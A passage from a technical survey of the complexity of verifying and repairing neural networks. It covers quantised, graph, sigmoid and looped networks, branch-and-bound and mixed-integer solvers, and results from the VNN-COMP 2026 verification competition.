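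Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why people train networks with gradient methods rather than with solvers for NP-complete problems. But gradient methods don't guarantee an exact optimum either, and they leave open how hard it is to get close to one. The hard instances also need enough data, because, as Bertschinger and colleagues note, a network with more hidden units than data points can exactly fit any data without contradictions.

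Some small networks are easier to train. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives a polynomial-time training algorithm for ReLU networks in which each hidden unit has at most one outgoing edge, provided the network's size is fixed and only the amount of data grows. It is not known whether such an algorithm exists for all fixed-size ReLU networks.

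### Repairing a network

If a network fails verification, its developers may want to change at most k weights so that the property holds on every allowed input. Asking whether such a change exists adds a quantifier alternation, ∃θ∀x, where θ stands for the new weights.

Wurm places repair in Σ₂ᵖ when the new weights must come from a finite list, and conjectures that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The backdoor construction from the third section proves the conjecture. We replace each patch input with an edge from an input fixed at 1, and let repair choose 0 or 1 as its weight. Choosing weights that keep the clause count below m on every remaining input is then the same problem as choosing a patch.

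If the new weights can be any real numbers in a box, repair belongs to ∃∀ℝ, the second level of a hierarchy built on ∃ℝ as the polynomial hierarchy is built on NP. Repair is ∃ℝ-hard, because with a single allowed input it becomes the fault question, with the desired outputs in place of the forbidden ones. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Schaefer and Štefankovič, 2022) showed that restricting quantifiers to bounded ranges does not make the complete problems at these levels easier.

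| Question about a ReLU network | Weights of limited precision | Real weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a harmful fault? | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Do some weights fit the data? | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Is there a repair? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | ∃ℝ-hard and in ∃∀ℝ |

Wurm conjectures that repair with real weights is ∃∀ℝ-complete. This claim is stronger than it looks because it would imply that every question in ∃∀ℝ can be rewritten so that its second quantifier ranges over bits instead of real numbers. Once we fix the weights, the network is piecewise linear in its inputs, so we only need to check for counterexamples at the corners of its linear pieces and along their unbounded directions, each of which a string of bits can identify.

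Practical methods avoid most of this difficulty by limiting which weights can change. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) changes one or two weights at a time. A network with 22 parameters has 231 pairs to try, and a network with 162 parameters has 13,041. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) changes the weights of a single layer to correct the output on finitely many inputs. It keeps the original pattern of active units, so the outputs depend linearly on the new weights and a linear program can find the smallest repair.

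For the last layer, we can extend this to all inputs in a bounded region. Suppose d weights are adjustable and all of them may change. Each input puts linear constraints on the weights, and the constraints from the corners of the network's linear pieces are enough. By Helly's theorem about convex sets, if no choice of weights works, then some set of at most d + 1 corners rules out every choice. Those corners are a short proof that no repair exists, so this repair problem is in co-NP, like ordinary verification, despite its ∃∀ prefix.

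### A query language with products

All the questions in this section can be written in first-order logic over the reals, which allows products and any number of alternations. Grohe and colleagues use it as a query language in which a symbol F stands for the function a network computes. It can even express derivatives. A number s is the slope of F at c if

∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x ( |x − c| < δ ⇒ |F(x) − F(c) − s·(x − c)| ≤ ε·|x − c| )

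which multiplies the unknowns s and x. Queries about F cannot mention weights. To ask about altered copies, we write out the network's layers as a formula in which the weights are variables.

An algorithm can decide every sentence of this logic. With a fixed number of quantifier alternations, polynomial memory is enough, but the general algorithm takes doubly exponential time. Grohe and colleagues note that any fixed query can be decided in time polynomial in the length of a quantifier-free formula that defines F. For a deep network, however, that formula can be exponentially longer than the network, because it has no variables for the hidden units.

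Their second language treats the network as a graph with numbers on its edges. Its quantifiers range over units, not real numbers, so a query can identify which hidden units barely affect an output, but it cannot range over all the values a weight might take. Queries in this language take polynomial time, but they can evaluate a network only if its depth is known in advance. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) discusses an extension with recursion.

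## Do finite precision, smooth activations and loops change the answer?

The theorems so far concern networks that compute exactly, use piecewise linear units and process each input once. Real hardware rounds numbers, many networks use smooth activation functions, and a controller may run the same network thousands of times in a row. Rounding alone leaves verification NP-complete. Smooth activations and loops can make it much harder, but mainly on ideal machines that store real numbers exactly.

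### Rounding inside the network

A quantised network stores its weights and intermediate values in a few bits each, so running it takes less memory and computation. Tesla, for example, designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks. Many quantised networks use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole number divided by a fixed power of two. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) model each unit as adding up its weighted inputs, rounding the sum down and cutting it off at the ends of the available range.

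Rounding can change whether a network meets its specification, in either direction. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(x/4), and output y = 4h. In exact arithmetic, y = x for every x ≥ 0. If the unit rounds down to whole numbers, the inputs 0 to 3 all give 0, and the inputs 4 to 7 all give 4. The claim that y is always within 1 of x for x ≥ 0 then holds for the exact network but fails for the quantised one at x = 3. The claim that y is never 3 holds only for the quantised network. Henzinger and colleagues cite an example beyond toy networks, in which Jia and Rinard found inputs that violate robustness in the floating-point version of a network whose exact version a verifier had proved robust.

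Alsmann and colleagues prove that reachability is NP-complete for quantised networks too. Membership in NP is easier to show than for exact networks because every input has a fixed number of bits, so a checker can read the proposed counterexample and run the network on it.

The hardness proof also becomes simpler with whole-number inputs, because the constraint 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 allows only 0 and 1 and rules out ½. The clause unit 1 − ReLU(1 − s) from the second section then works as intended, and ReLU(p + q − 1) joins two clause values with "and". Every value in this network can stay between −4 and 3, so the problem is already hard with three bits per number.

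Low precision makes verification easier if the network has few inputs. An 8-bit network with three inputs has about 16.8 million possible input combinations, so we can try them all. The second section's hardness result for deep networks with a single input does not apply here, because it requires an input with many digits.

### Truth tables inside wide numbers

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification uses bit-vector logic, which represents numbers as rows of bits and can apply "and", "or" and "not" to them bit by bit. They reduced from the standard PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula, with any number of quantifier alternations, is true.

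The formula ∀u ∃v (v ≠ u) is true. The two cases are u = 0 and u = 1, so we can write the values of u as the row 01. The row for v is a truth table that gives the value of v in each case. The row 10 differs from 01 in both places, so choosing it for v proves the formula. In ∃v ∀u (v ≠ u), v may not depend on u, so its row must be 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both places, so this formula is false.

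With k universal variables, each row needs 2ᵏ bits. The network produces the fixed rows for the universal variables. It also copies blocks of bits within the other rows, so that no existential variable depends on a later universal variable. One bit-vector formula then checks all 2ᵏ cases at once.

The proof relies on writing the width compactly, in binary. For 20 universal variables, the rows are 1,048,576 bits wide, but that number takes only 21 binary digits to write.

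### Which combination gives which class

Alsmann and colleagues untangle three choices that affect the result:

- **Specification language.** The specification may use linear constraints or bit-vector logic.
- **Time of rounding.** The problem may supply a network that is already quantised, or a network with exact rational weights and an instruction to round it to a given width.
- **Notation for the width.** Unary notation uses as many symbols as there are bits, while binary notation is exponentially shorter.

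The weights of an already quantised network are written out at their full bit width, so the width is in effect given in unary. Rounding a rational network to a width given in unary takes polynomial time and produces the same case. The table uses NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a proposed answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

| Network | Linear constraints | Bit-vector logic |
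|---|---|---|
| Already quantised, or width in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rounded to a binary width, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rounded to a binary width, floating-point with a constant exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rounded to a binary width, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The PSPACE algorithm reads all the numbers from the last bit to the first, as in addition by hand, and stores little more than the carries and a guessed activation pattern. In general floating-point arithmetic, adding two numbers may require shifting one by exponentially many places, so the algorithm would have to store too many bits. The exact complexity class is open in that case.

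The linear results for widths written in binary are less secure than the rest of the table. Their proof relies on rounding the network in polynomial time, but a width of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, while a weight of 1/3 rounded to that many binary places takes about a million.

PSPACE-hardness needs the network, the bit-vector logic and the binary width together, but each of the two papers attributes the extra hardness to only one of them. Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the quantised network, because satisfiability of the bit-vector formula alone is in NP, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the bit-vector logic, because the problem stays in NP with linear constraints.

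The complexity also depends on how the length of a bit shift is encoded. In Henzinger's model, a network can shift a row by a number of places written in binary. In Alsmann's model, a shift by s places needs a weight of 2⁻ˢ, which takes about s digits to write. A short argument that is in neither paper shows that long shifts make the problem NEXPTIME-complete. With long shifts, a specification can compare each case with the case in which one chosen universal variable has the opposite value. It can therefore make an existential variable independent of any set of universal variables, not only of the later ones. Deciding Boolean formulas with such freely chosen dependencies is known to be NEXPTIME-complete. Shifts by a single place still give PSPACE-hardness, because neighbouring bit positions can represent successive steps of a computation.

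Deployed systems belong in the first row of the table, because their numbers have at most about 64 bits and their weights are already in memory. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that verifying quantised networks is feasible, with no asymptotic overhead over exact arithmetic. That holds for the complexity class, but existing solvers are not necessarily as fast on quantised networks. A fixed-point ReLU is a step function with one step for each value it can output, so a linear program can no longer treat "on" as a single case.

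Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. Their improved encoding settled all 99 robustness questions at the smallest attack radius and 54 of 97 at four times that radius. The best earlier encoding settled 92 at the smallest radius and 1 at the larger one.

### Quantised graph networks

A feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs, so at finite precision its counterexamples are always short. A graph neural network accepts graphs of any size. In each layer, every node combines its own values with the sum of its neighbours' values.

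Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, give the example of a network that detects bots on a social network. One requirement is that every account sending at least 100 messages a minute scores at least 0.6, whatever accounts surround it. Their toy network divides the number of messages by 125, so the lowest possible score for such an account is 0.8 and the requirement holds. It would fail if the required score were 0.9.

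The problem is PSPACE-complete even with linear constraints, a width written in unary and three-bit numbers. The quantifier ranges over graphs, and the smallest counterexample may be exponentially large. If every node has two successors and the network has 30 layers, the relevant part of the graph can be a tree with more than a billion nodes. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can explore the tree one branch at a time. If the number of layers is fixed and the number of neighbours has a limit written in unary, the problem is in co-NP.

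Many graph networks also have a global readout, which adds up the values of all nodes and passes the sum to every node. This rules out checking one branch at a time. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether such a network accepts some graph that meets a given condition is NEXPTIME-complete. Deciding whether it accepts all such graphs is complete for the complementary class, coNEXPTIME. Neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP. The proof of the upper bound regroups long sums, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic, so the bound covers only suitable fixed-point formats.

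If we consider only graphs up to a given size, the two problems with readout become NP-complete and co-NP-complete. Any deployed system has such a limit, because the graph has to fit in memory. The guarantee then covers only graphs within the limit, which a social network may outgrow.

### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential function

The sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar shape between −1 and 1. Neither has linear pieces, so guessing an activation pattern doesn't reduce the network to a linear program. We can still translate each unit into a formula, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to

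(eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ

The specification then becomes a sentence about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Without the exponential, an algorithm can decide every such sentence, as the previous section explained. Whether this is still possible with the exponential is Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s and which Bollig listed as unsolved in April 2026. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) describes decidability as depending on contested hypotheses. One of these is Schanuel's conjecture about transcendental numbers, which would imply that an algorithm exists.

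An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore also verify sigmoid and tanh networks. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove a converse. Any algorithm that can verify all networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units would solve Tarski's problem. NLReLU is a logarithmic version of ReLU:

NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1)

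This unit makes it easy to see why linear constraints on a network's outputs can be so expressive. Logarithms turn products into sums, so for numbers a, b and c that are at least 1,

c = a·b  exactly when  NLReLU(c − 1) = NLReLU(a − 1) + NLReLU(b − 1)

The condition on the right is linear in the outputs of three units. The same unit gives the exponential, because y = NLReLU(x) with x ≥ 0 means x = eʸ − 1. Any other real number is a difference of two numbers that are at least 1, so these constructions extend to all products and exponentials.

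The theorem does not show that networks with only sigmoid units are this hard. *Verisig* (2018) proves that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their parameters.

The difficulty also arises only in borderline cases. Suppose the output must stay above a number c on a closed, bounded region. If some input gives an output below c, a search through rational inputs will eventually find one. If the lowest output is above c, we can prove it by dividing the region into small enough pieces and bounding the output on each. If we run both methods together, they can both run forever only if the lowest output is exactly c, and allowing a small tolerance around c removes that case.

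Verification is decidable for a deployed network because the network has only finitely many possible inputs. An 8-bit sigmoid is a table of 256 values. Verification is again in NP for any activation function that the hardware computes in polynomial time, since a checker can run the network on the proposed counterexample. The answer applies only to one implementation, because another software library may round the sigmoid differently.

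### Networks that run in a loop

Bournez and colleagues study ReLU networks whose output becomes their next input. Each network maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four such numbers and has at most four units per layer. They ask whether some starting point in a given region reaches a target region within T steps.

The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, following a finite table of rules. The network's first number holds the tape to the left of the head, the second holds the machine's state and the rest of the tape, the third is working space, and the fourth is a validity flag.

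To store a string of bits in one number, the construction writes it in base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The string 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. Ordinary binary notation would not work, because its first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network is continuous. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap leaves room for a continuous function that reads the first digit:

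lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − ½) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾)

For x = 31/64, lead(x) = 1. The network removes that digit by computing 4x − lead(x) = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4 and represents the remaining bits, 11. To add a digit d at the front, it computes (x + d)/4. To move the head, it removes a digit from one side of the tape and adds it to the other.

Siegelmann and Sontag used this kind of encoding in 1991, but it does not directly suit verification, where the starting region is a box and almost none of its points encode a tape. From an invalid point, the simulation could reach the target for reasons unrelated to the Turing machine. The network cannot first convert every point to a valid code, because the valid codes are isolated from one another and a continuous function from a box to such a set must be constant.

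The network instead checks each digit before using it. With z = 4x, it computes

err(z) = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(½ − |z − 5/2|)

which is 0 when the first digit is valid and positive otherwise. The flag keeps the largest error so far, so it can never fall, and the target region requires it to be 0. The starting value ⅓ is 0.111… in base 4 and passes every check. The value ⅛ is 0.02 in base 4, so it sets the flag to ½ in the first step. The value 25/64, or 0.121, passes at first. Once the head reaches the second digit, x is 9/16 and the flag rises to ¼. Digits that the head never reaches don't matter.

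The complexity of the question depends on the time limit:

| Time limit T | Exact real numbers, width 4 | Finite precision, any width |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| None | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |

If the step limit T is written in unary, it is no larger than the problem's description, so we can write out T copies of the network and verify them as one deep network. In binary, 41 digits are enough for a limit of more than a trillion steps. Without a limit, verification includes the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. Verification is then undecidable even for one fixed network, because that network can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program written on its tape.

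Verifying a single pass through an ordinary feedforward network is NP-complete even at width 4, if the depth is unlimited. According to Bournez and colleagues, the problem is also NP-complete at width 3 and takes polynomial time at width 1, while width 2 is open.

If the number of bits per value is written in unary, the last column of the table follows from an argument about memory. An algorithm can guess a starting point and run the network step by step, storing only the current values and a step counter. This takes polynomial memory, even for exponentially many steps. The problem is PSPACE-hard because a network whose values are 0 and 1 can carry out one step of any computation that uses polynomial memory.

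The simulation of an unlimited tape quickly fails on real hardware because each shift multiplies an error by 4. An error of 2⁻⁵³, typical of 64-bit floating-point numbers, grows to about ½ after 26 shifts. A loop at finite precision also has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat one. A computer can list all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations of four 8-bit numbers, but four 32-bit numbers have about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many to list.

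Deployed loops also run for a limited time. A controller that runs its network ten times a second for an hour takes 36,000 steps. Verifying the whole hour is a problem in NP if the controlled system can also be simulated in polynomial time, but the formula contains 36,000 copies of the network. Bournez and colleagues expect loops that never magnify small differences to be easier to verify over long periods, but have not proved this.

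## How do exact solvers work, and how far do they get?

Exact solvers handle specifications with one block of quantifiers, such as the reachability question from the second section. A solver could answer this question by solving one linear program per activation pattern. Existing methods also split the problem into cases, but try to rule out many patterns at once.

We can compare them on the max network from earlier, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is that the output stays below 1.5. This holds because the output is the larger input, which is at most 1, but a solver has to derive that from the weights.

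### Case splits in an SMT solver

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for a branch of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. Each choice turns one unit on or off. The arithmetic procedure checks whether the linear constraints still have a solution. If not, the search goes back and changes a choice.

The solver also records which choices caused the failure. In the example, turning on both h₂ and h₃ requires x₂ > 0 and −x₂ > 0, which is impossible. The solver adds the rule that h₂ and h₃ are never on together, which removes two of the eight patterns. In a network with 300 units, a rule about two units still removes a quarter of all patterns. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes NeuralSAT, one of the solvers that learn such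 rules.

Reluplex, the 2017 solver from the second section, delays case splits. It first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the equations h = ReLU(z), then adjusts the units that violate these equations, and splits on a unit only if repeated adjustments fail. Its successor Marabou can also add up the violations of all these equations and try to reduce the total to zero.

### Mixed-integer programming

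As in the fifth section, each ReLU in a mixed-integer program gets a variable a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. Suppose we know that the weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The following constraints then describe h = ReLU(z) exactly:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h = z. If a = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. In both cases the other upper bound on h is redundant. This is a big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that often replaces u and −l.

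The solver first lets every a be any number between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. If that program has no solution, the property holds. Otherwise the solver picks an a with a fractional value and tries 0 and 1 in turn.

The constants l and u affect how much work this takes. When a can be fractional, the constraints allow h to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l). For h₁ in the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so at z = 0 the constraints allow h₁ to be as large as 1, although its true value is 0. With l = −100 and u = 100, it could be as large as 50. Large constants also magnify rounding errors. If a solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero and u is 10,000, a unit that is supposed to be off can output 0.1.

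### Branch and bound

The most successful tools compute bounds on the output directly and split only where the bounds are too loose. The simplest bounds are intervals. In the example, h₁ is at most 2, h₂ is at most 1 and h₃ is at least 0, so y is at most 3. This bound ignores that a large h₁ requires a small x₂, while a large h₂ requires a large x₂.

Linear bounds keep track of such connections. When z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, a ReLU lies between two straight lines:

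λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here λ can be any number from 0 to 1, and the upper line is the same as in the mixed-integer program. In the example, h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ + 1)/2, and setting λ = 0 gives h₃ ≥ 0. Combining these bounds cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁/2 + 3/2, which is at most 2.

That is better than 3 but still above 1.5, so we split on the sign of x₂, which settles both h₂ and h₃. The table shows the whole search.

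| Region | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x₁/2 + 3/2 | 2 | Split on x₂ |
| x₂ ≤ 0 | 2x₁/3 + x₂/3 + 2/3 | 4/3 | Safe |
| x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁/3 + 2x₂/3 + 2/3 | 5/3 | Split on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ | 1 | Safe |
| x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₂ | 1 | Safe |

The bounds improve because each split narrows the range of x₂ or makes a unit exactly linear. Once we know x₂ ≤ 0, one bound covers both signs of x₁ − x₂. If the limit were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the fourth region would contain a counterexample, such as (1, 0).

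When a region fixes every unit, a linear program gives the exact answer, so the method is complete. In the worst case, it has to examine exponentially many regions. α,β-CROWN, the best-known tool of this kind, bounds each region without solving a linear program. It gives each sign condition a multiplier, includes the multipliers in the bound, and tunes them and the slopes λ by gradient descent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the tool can bound up to hundreds of thousands of regions in a single pass on a graphics processor.

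### A loop for ∃∀ questions

None of these methods answers an ∃∀ question in a single call. Suppose we want to know whether there is a u such that φ(u, v) is true for every v, where u might be a backdoor trigger and v the rest of the input. We can combine two kinds of one-block query in a loop:

1. Keep a finite list of inputs v, which may start empty.
2. Look for a candidate u that makes φ(u, v) true for every v on the list. If there is none, the answer is no.
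3. Ask the verifier for an input v that makes φ(u, v) false. If there is none, the answer is yes, and u is a solution.
4. Add v to the list and go back to step 2.

In the third section, this loop showed that the three-clause network has no trigger. With the fourth clause added, the target class wins whenever the clause count is below 3.5. If the first candidate is (0, 0), the verifier returns c = 1, which also defeats (0, 1). The next candidate might be (1, 0), which c = 0 defeats. Only (1, 1) is left, and the verifier finds no input that defeats it, so it is a trigger.

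Every round removes at least one candidate, so the loop ends if there are finitely many candidates. It also ends if there are finitely many inputs, because no input can be a counterexample twice.

With real numbers, the loop can run forever. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(v − u), where u and v lie between 0 and 1, and we want a u that makes the output 0 for every v. Only u = 1 works. If the first candidate is u = 0, the verifier may return the counterexample v = ½. The next candidate may then be ½ and the next counterexample ¾, and so on without ever reaching 1.

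We can prevent this by removing more candidates in each round. If u and v are both network inputs, each activation pattern gives linear constraints on them. Eliminating v leaves constraints that describe every u that fails under that pattern. In this example, the unit is on for some v exactly when u < 1, so the first round removes every u below 1. A network has finitely many patterns, so this version always ends.

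The basic loop may still need exponentially many rounds. Let u consist of n bits and v of n numbers between 0 and 1, and let the network compute

|u₁ − v₁| + … + |uₙ − vₙ|

with two ReLU units per term. We ask for a u that keeps the output at ½ or more for every v. There is none, because v = u gives 0. But two different choices of u are always at least 1 apart, so no v can be closer than ½ to both. Each counterexample therefore removes only one candidate, and the loop needs 2ⁿ rounds, more than a million for n = 20.

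This question is easy if we answer with the rule "choose v = u" instead of a list of inputs. Removing candidates by activation pattern also answers the question in one round, because v = u satisfies every pattern's conditions as long as those conditions include the borderline case z = 0. The limit on verifier calls from the third section still applies to networks in general.

### What the query languages allow

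VNN-LIB is the standard format for sending queries to neural network verifiers. Its first version assumed a single network with one input and one output. To compare networks, users had to merge them into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version in which one query can refer to several networks and compare their inputs, outputs and hidden values. A query can declare the same network twice, which is enough to express injectivity, monotonicity and non-interference. It can also declare networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after quantisation.

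VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't support alternation. Its formulas contain no quantifiers, and every query checks whether some assignment of input values makes all the assertions true. The networks are supplied as files, so a query cannot range over alternative networks. The format can still express both queries in the loop if u and v are inputs, but a separate program has to run the loop. For step 2, we declare one copy of the network for each listed input and require all copies to share the same u. If u stands for weights, step 2 becomes the fitting problem from the earlier sections and needs a different tool.

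Vehicle is a higher-level language with explicit "forall" and "exists", and its compiler produces VNN-LIB queries. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey exclude alternating quantifiers because solvers accept only satisfiability queries (*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*). Vehicle's *Quantifiers* manual page gives surjectivity as an example of a property users cannot write.

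The restriction applies only to infinite domains, because Vehicle expands a quantifier over a finite list into separate cases. A user can therefore check whether any of the 512 black-and-white fillings of a 3 × 3 patch is a trigger, using up to 512 queries.

### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" earn no points. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points.

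α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one wrong answer. The other 208 instances, about 6%, ended in a timeout, an error or "unknown", which the overall results do not separate. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved instances and no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

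SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, only runs an attack and then computes bounds without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so more elaborate methods help mostly with proving that a property holds.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
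| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Solvers have improved considerably on the collision-avoidance networks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each. Four tools also solved every instance built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so the worst-case hardness described in the second section does not yet appear at that size.

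The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The specifications for VGGNet16 allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, and when the change is small, most units cannot switch. The traffic sign networks are much smaller, but their weights and activations are mostly restricted to −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 traffic sign instances, and no tool proved that any of the other nine hold.

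These percentages depend on which instances people submitted. For CIFAR-100, for example, the proposers left out images that a basic bounding method could verify. A broader test ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify. The solver had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions and ran out of time on 2,994, or 5%.

Even a few timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Of the two classifiers trained for small perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, the narrower one was provably correct and robust on 66.0% of images and the wider one on 60.3%. But α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. The wider network's true figure could therefore be as high as 74.6%, and it may be the more robust of the two.

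The 2025 competition had seven ranked tools and 16 regular benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The penalty for a wrong answer was the same as in 2026. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in 2025. It solved more in 2026, but that does not show progress, because the competition had grown to 24 regular benchmarks. NeuralSAT fell from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026, when the organisers counted 94 of its results as wrong, 86 of them on one benchmark of sentence classifiers.

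### Answers that nobody can check

The organisers accept the answer "holds" unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a wrong proof can go unnoticed. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT answered "holds" for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123, and no tool found a counterexample. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most images on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

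ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its answers may be wrong. Its result accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points by which the winner, α,β-CROWN, missed a perfect score. ACT finished tenth overall and gave seven wrong answers on a benchmark about distorted digits. Another benchmark tests for such mistakes with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer there. In the long term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs that other programs can check.

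### Rounding errors and counterexamples

Many solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, although the deployed network rounds its results. In 2025, the competition's organisers found that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware. They therefore published two rankings, one that required an exact violation on the evaluation machine and one that allowed an error of one millionth.

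This small tolerance changed 12 of NeuralSAT's "holds" answers and 382 of SobolBox's from correct to wrong. SobolBox estimates a network's range by sampling and optimisation and does not claim to be sound. Two other tools swapped places in the ranking.

A tolerance can also change which property a solver checks. Suppose a network computes y = x for inputs between 0 and 1, and the specification forbids outputs of 1.0000005 or more. The property holds if the input limits are exact, but if inputs may exceed them by a millionth, x = 1.0000005 is an acceptable counterexample. Either answer can therefore be correct, depending on the tolerance.

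The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network in a fixed software environment and sort the counterexamples into two groups. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample also proves that any tool answering "holds" was wrong. If the output misses the forbidden region by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools. In the example, x = 1 now falls into the second group, so both answers still earn 10 points, although only "holds" is correct. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise and note that borderline cases can still depend on how the software rounds.

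A VNN-LIB 2.0 query normally names the number format that the network uses, such as 32-bit floating point. If it uses the type "real" instead, the query's author accepts that the answer may not apply to the deployed network. Another approach is to verify the code that implements the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGGNet16 has.

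### How large are the verified networks?

VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026. Methods that compute bounds without branching have been applied to a language model of similar size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used one to test whether tiny perturbations could change the next token predicted by GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It tested 50 samples at each perturbation size. In one setting, an attack changed the prediction on two samples that the method had certified, so the method is not sound in that setting.

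Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with a single hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights by splitting it across two graphics processors, but their complete verification result was for a CIFAR-100 classifier with a few million parameters. Memory was the main obstacle. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes λ used more memory than the weights.

Current language models are much larger. In November 2026, Simon Willison's blog carried a post about running Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. It has almost 200 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and more than 350,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. The specifications are also much narrower than what people would want to prove about a language model. They cover small changes to one image or text at a time, while a chatbot has to handle any text its users enter.

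## What do relaxations, tolerances and sampling give up?

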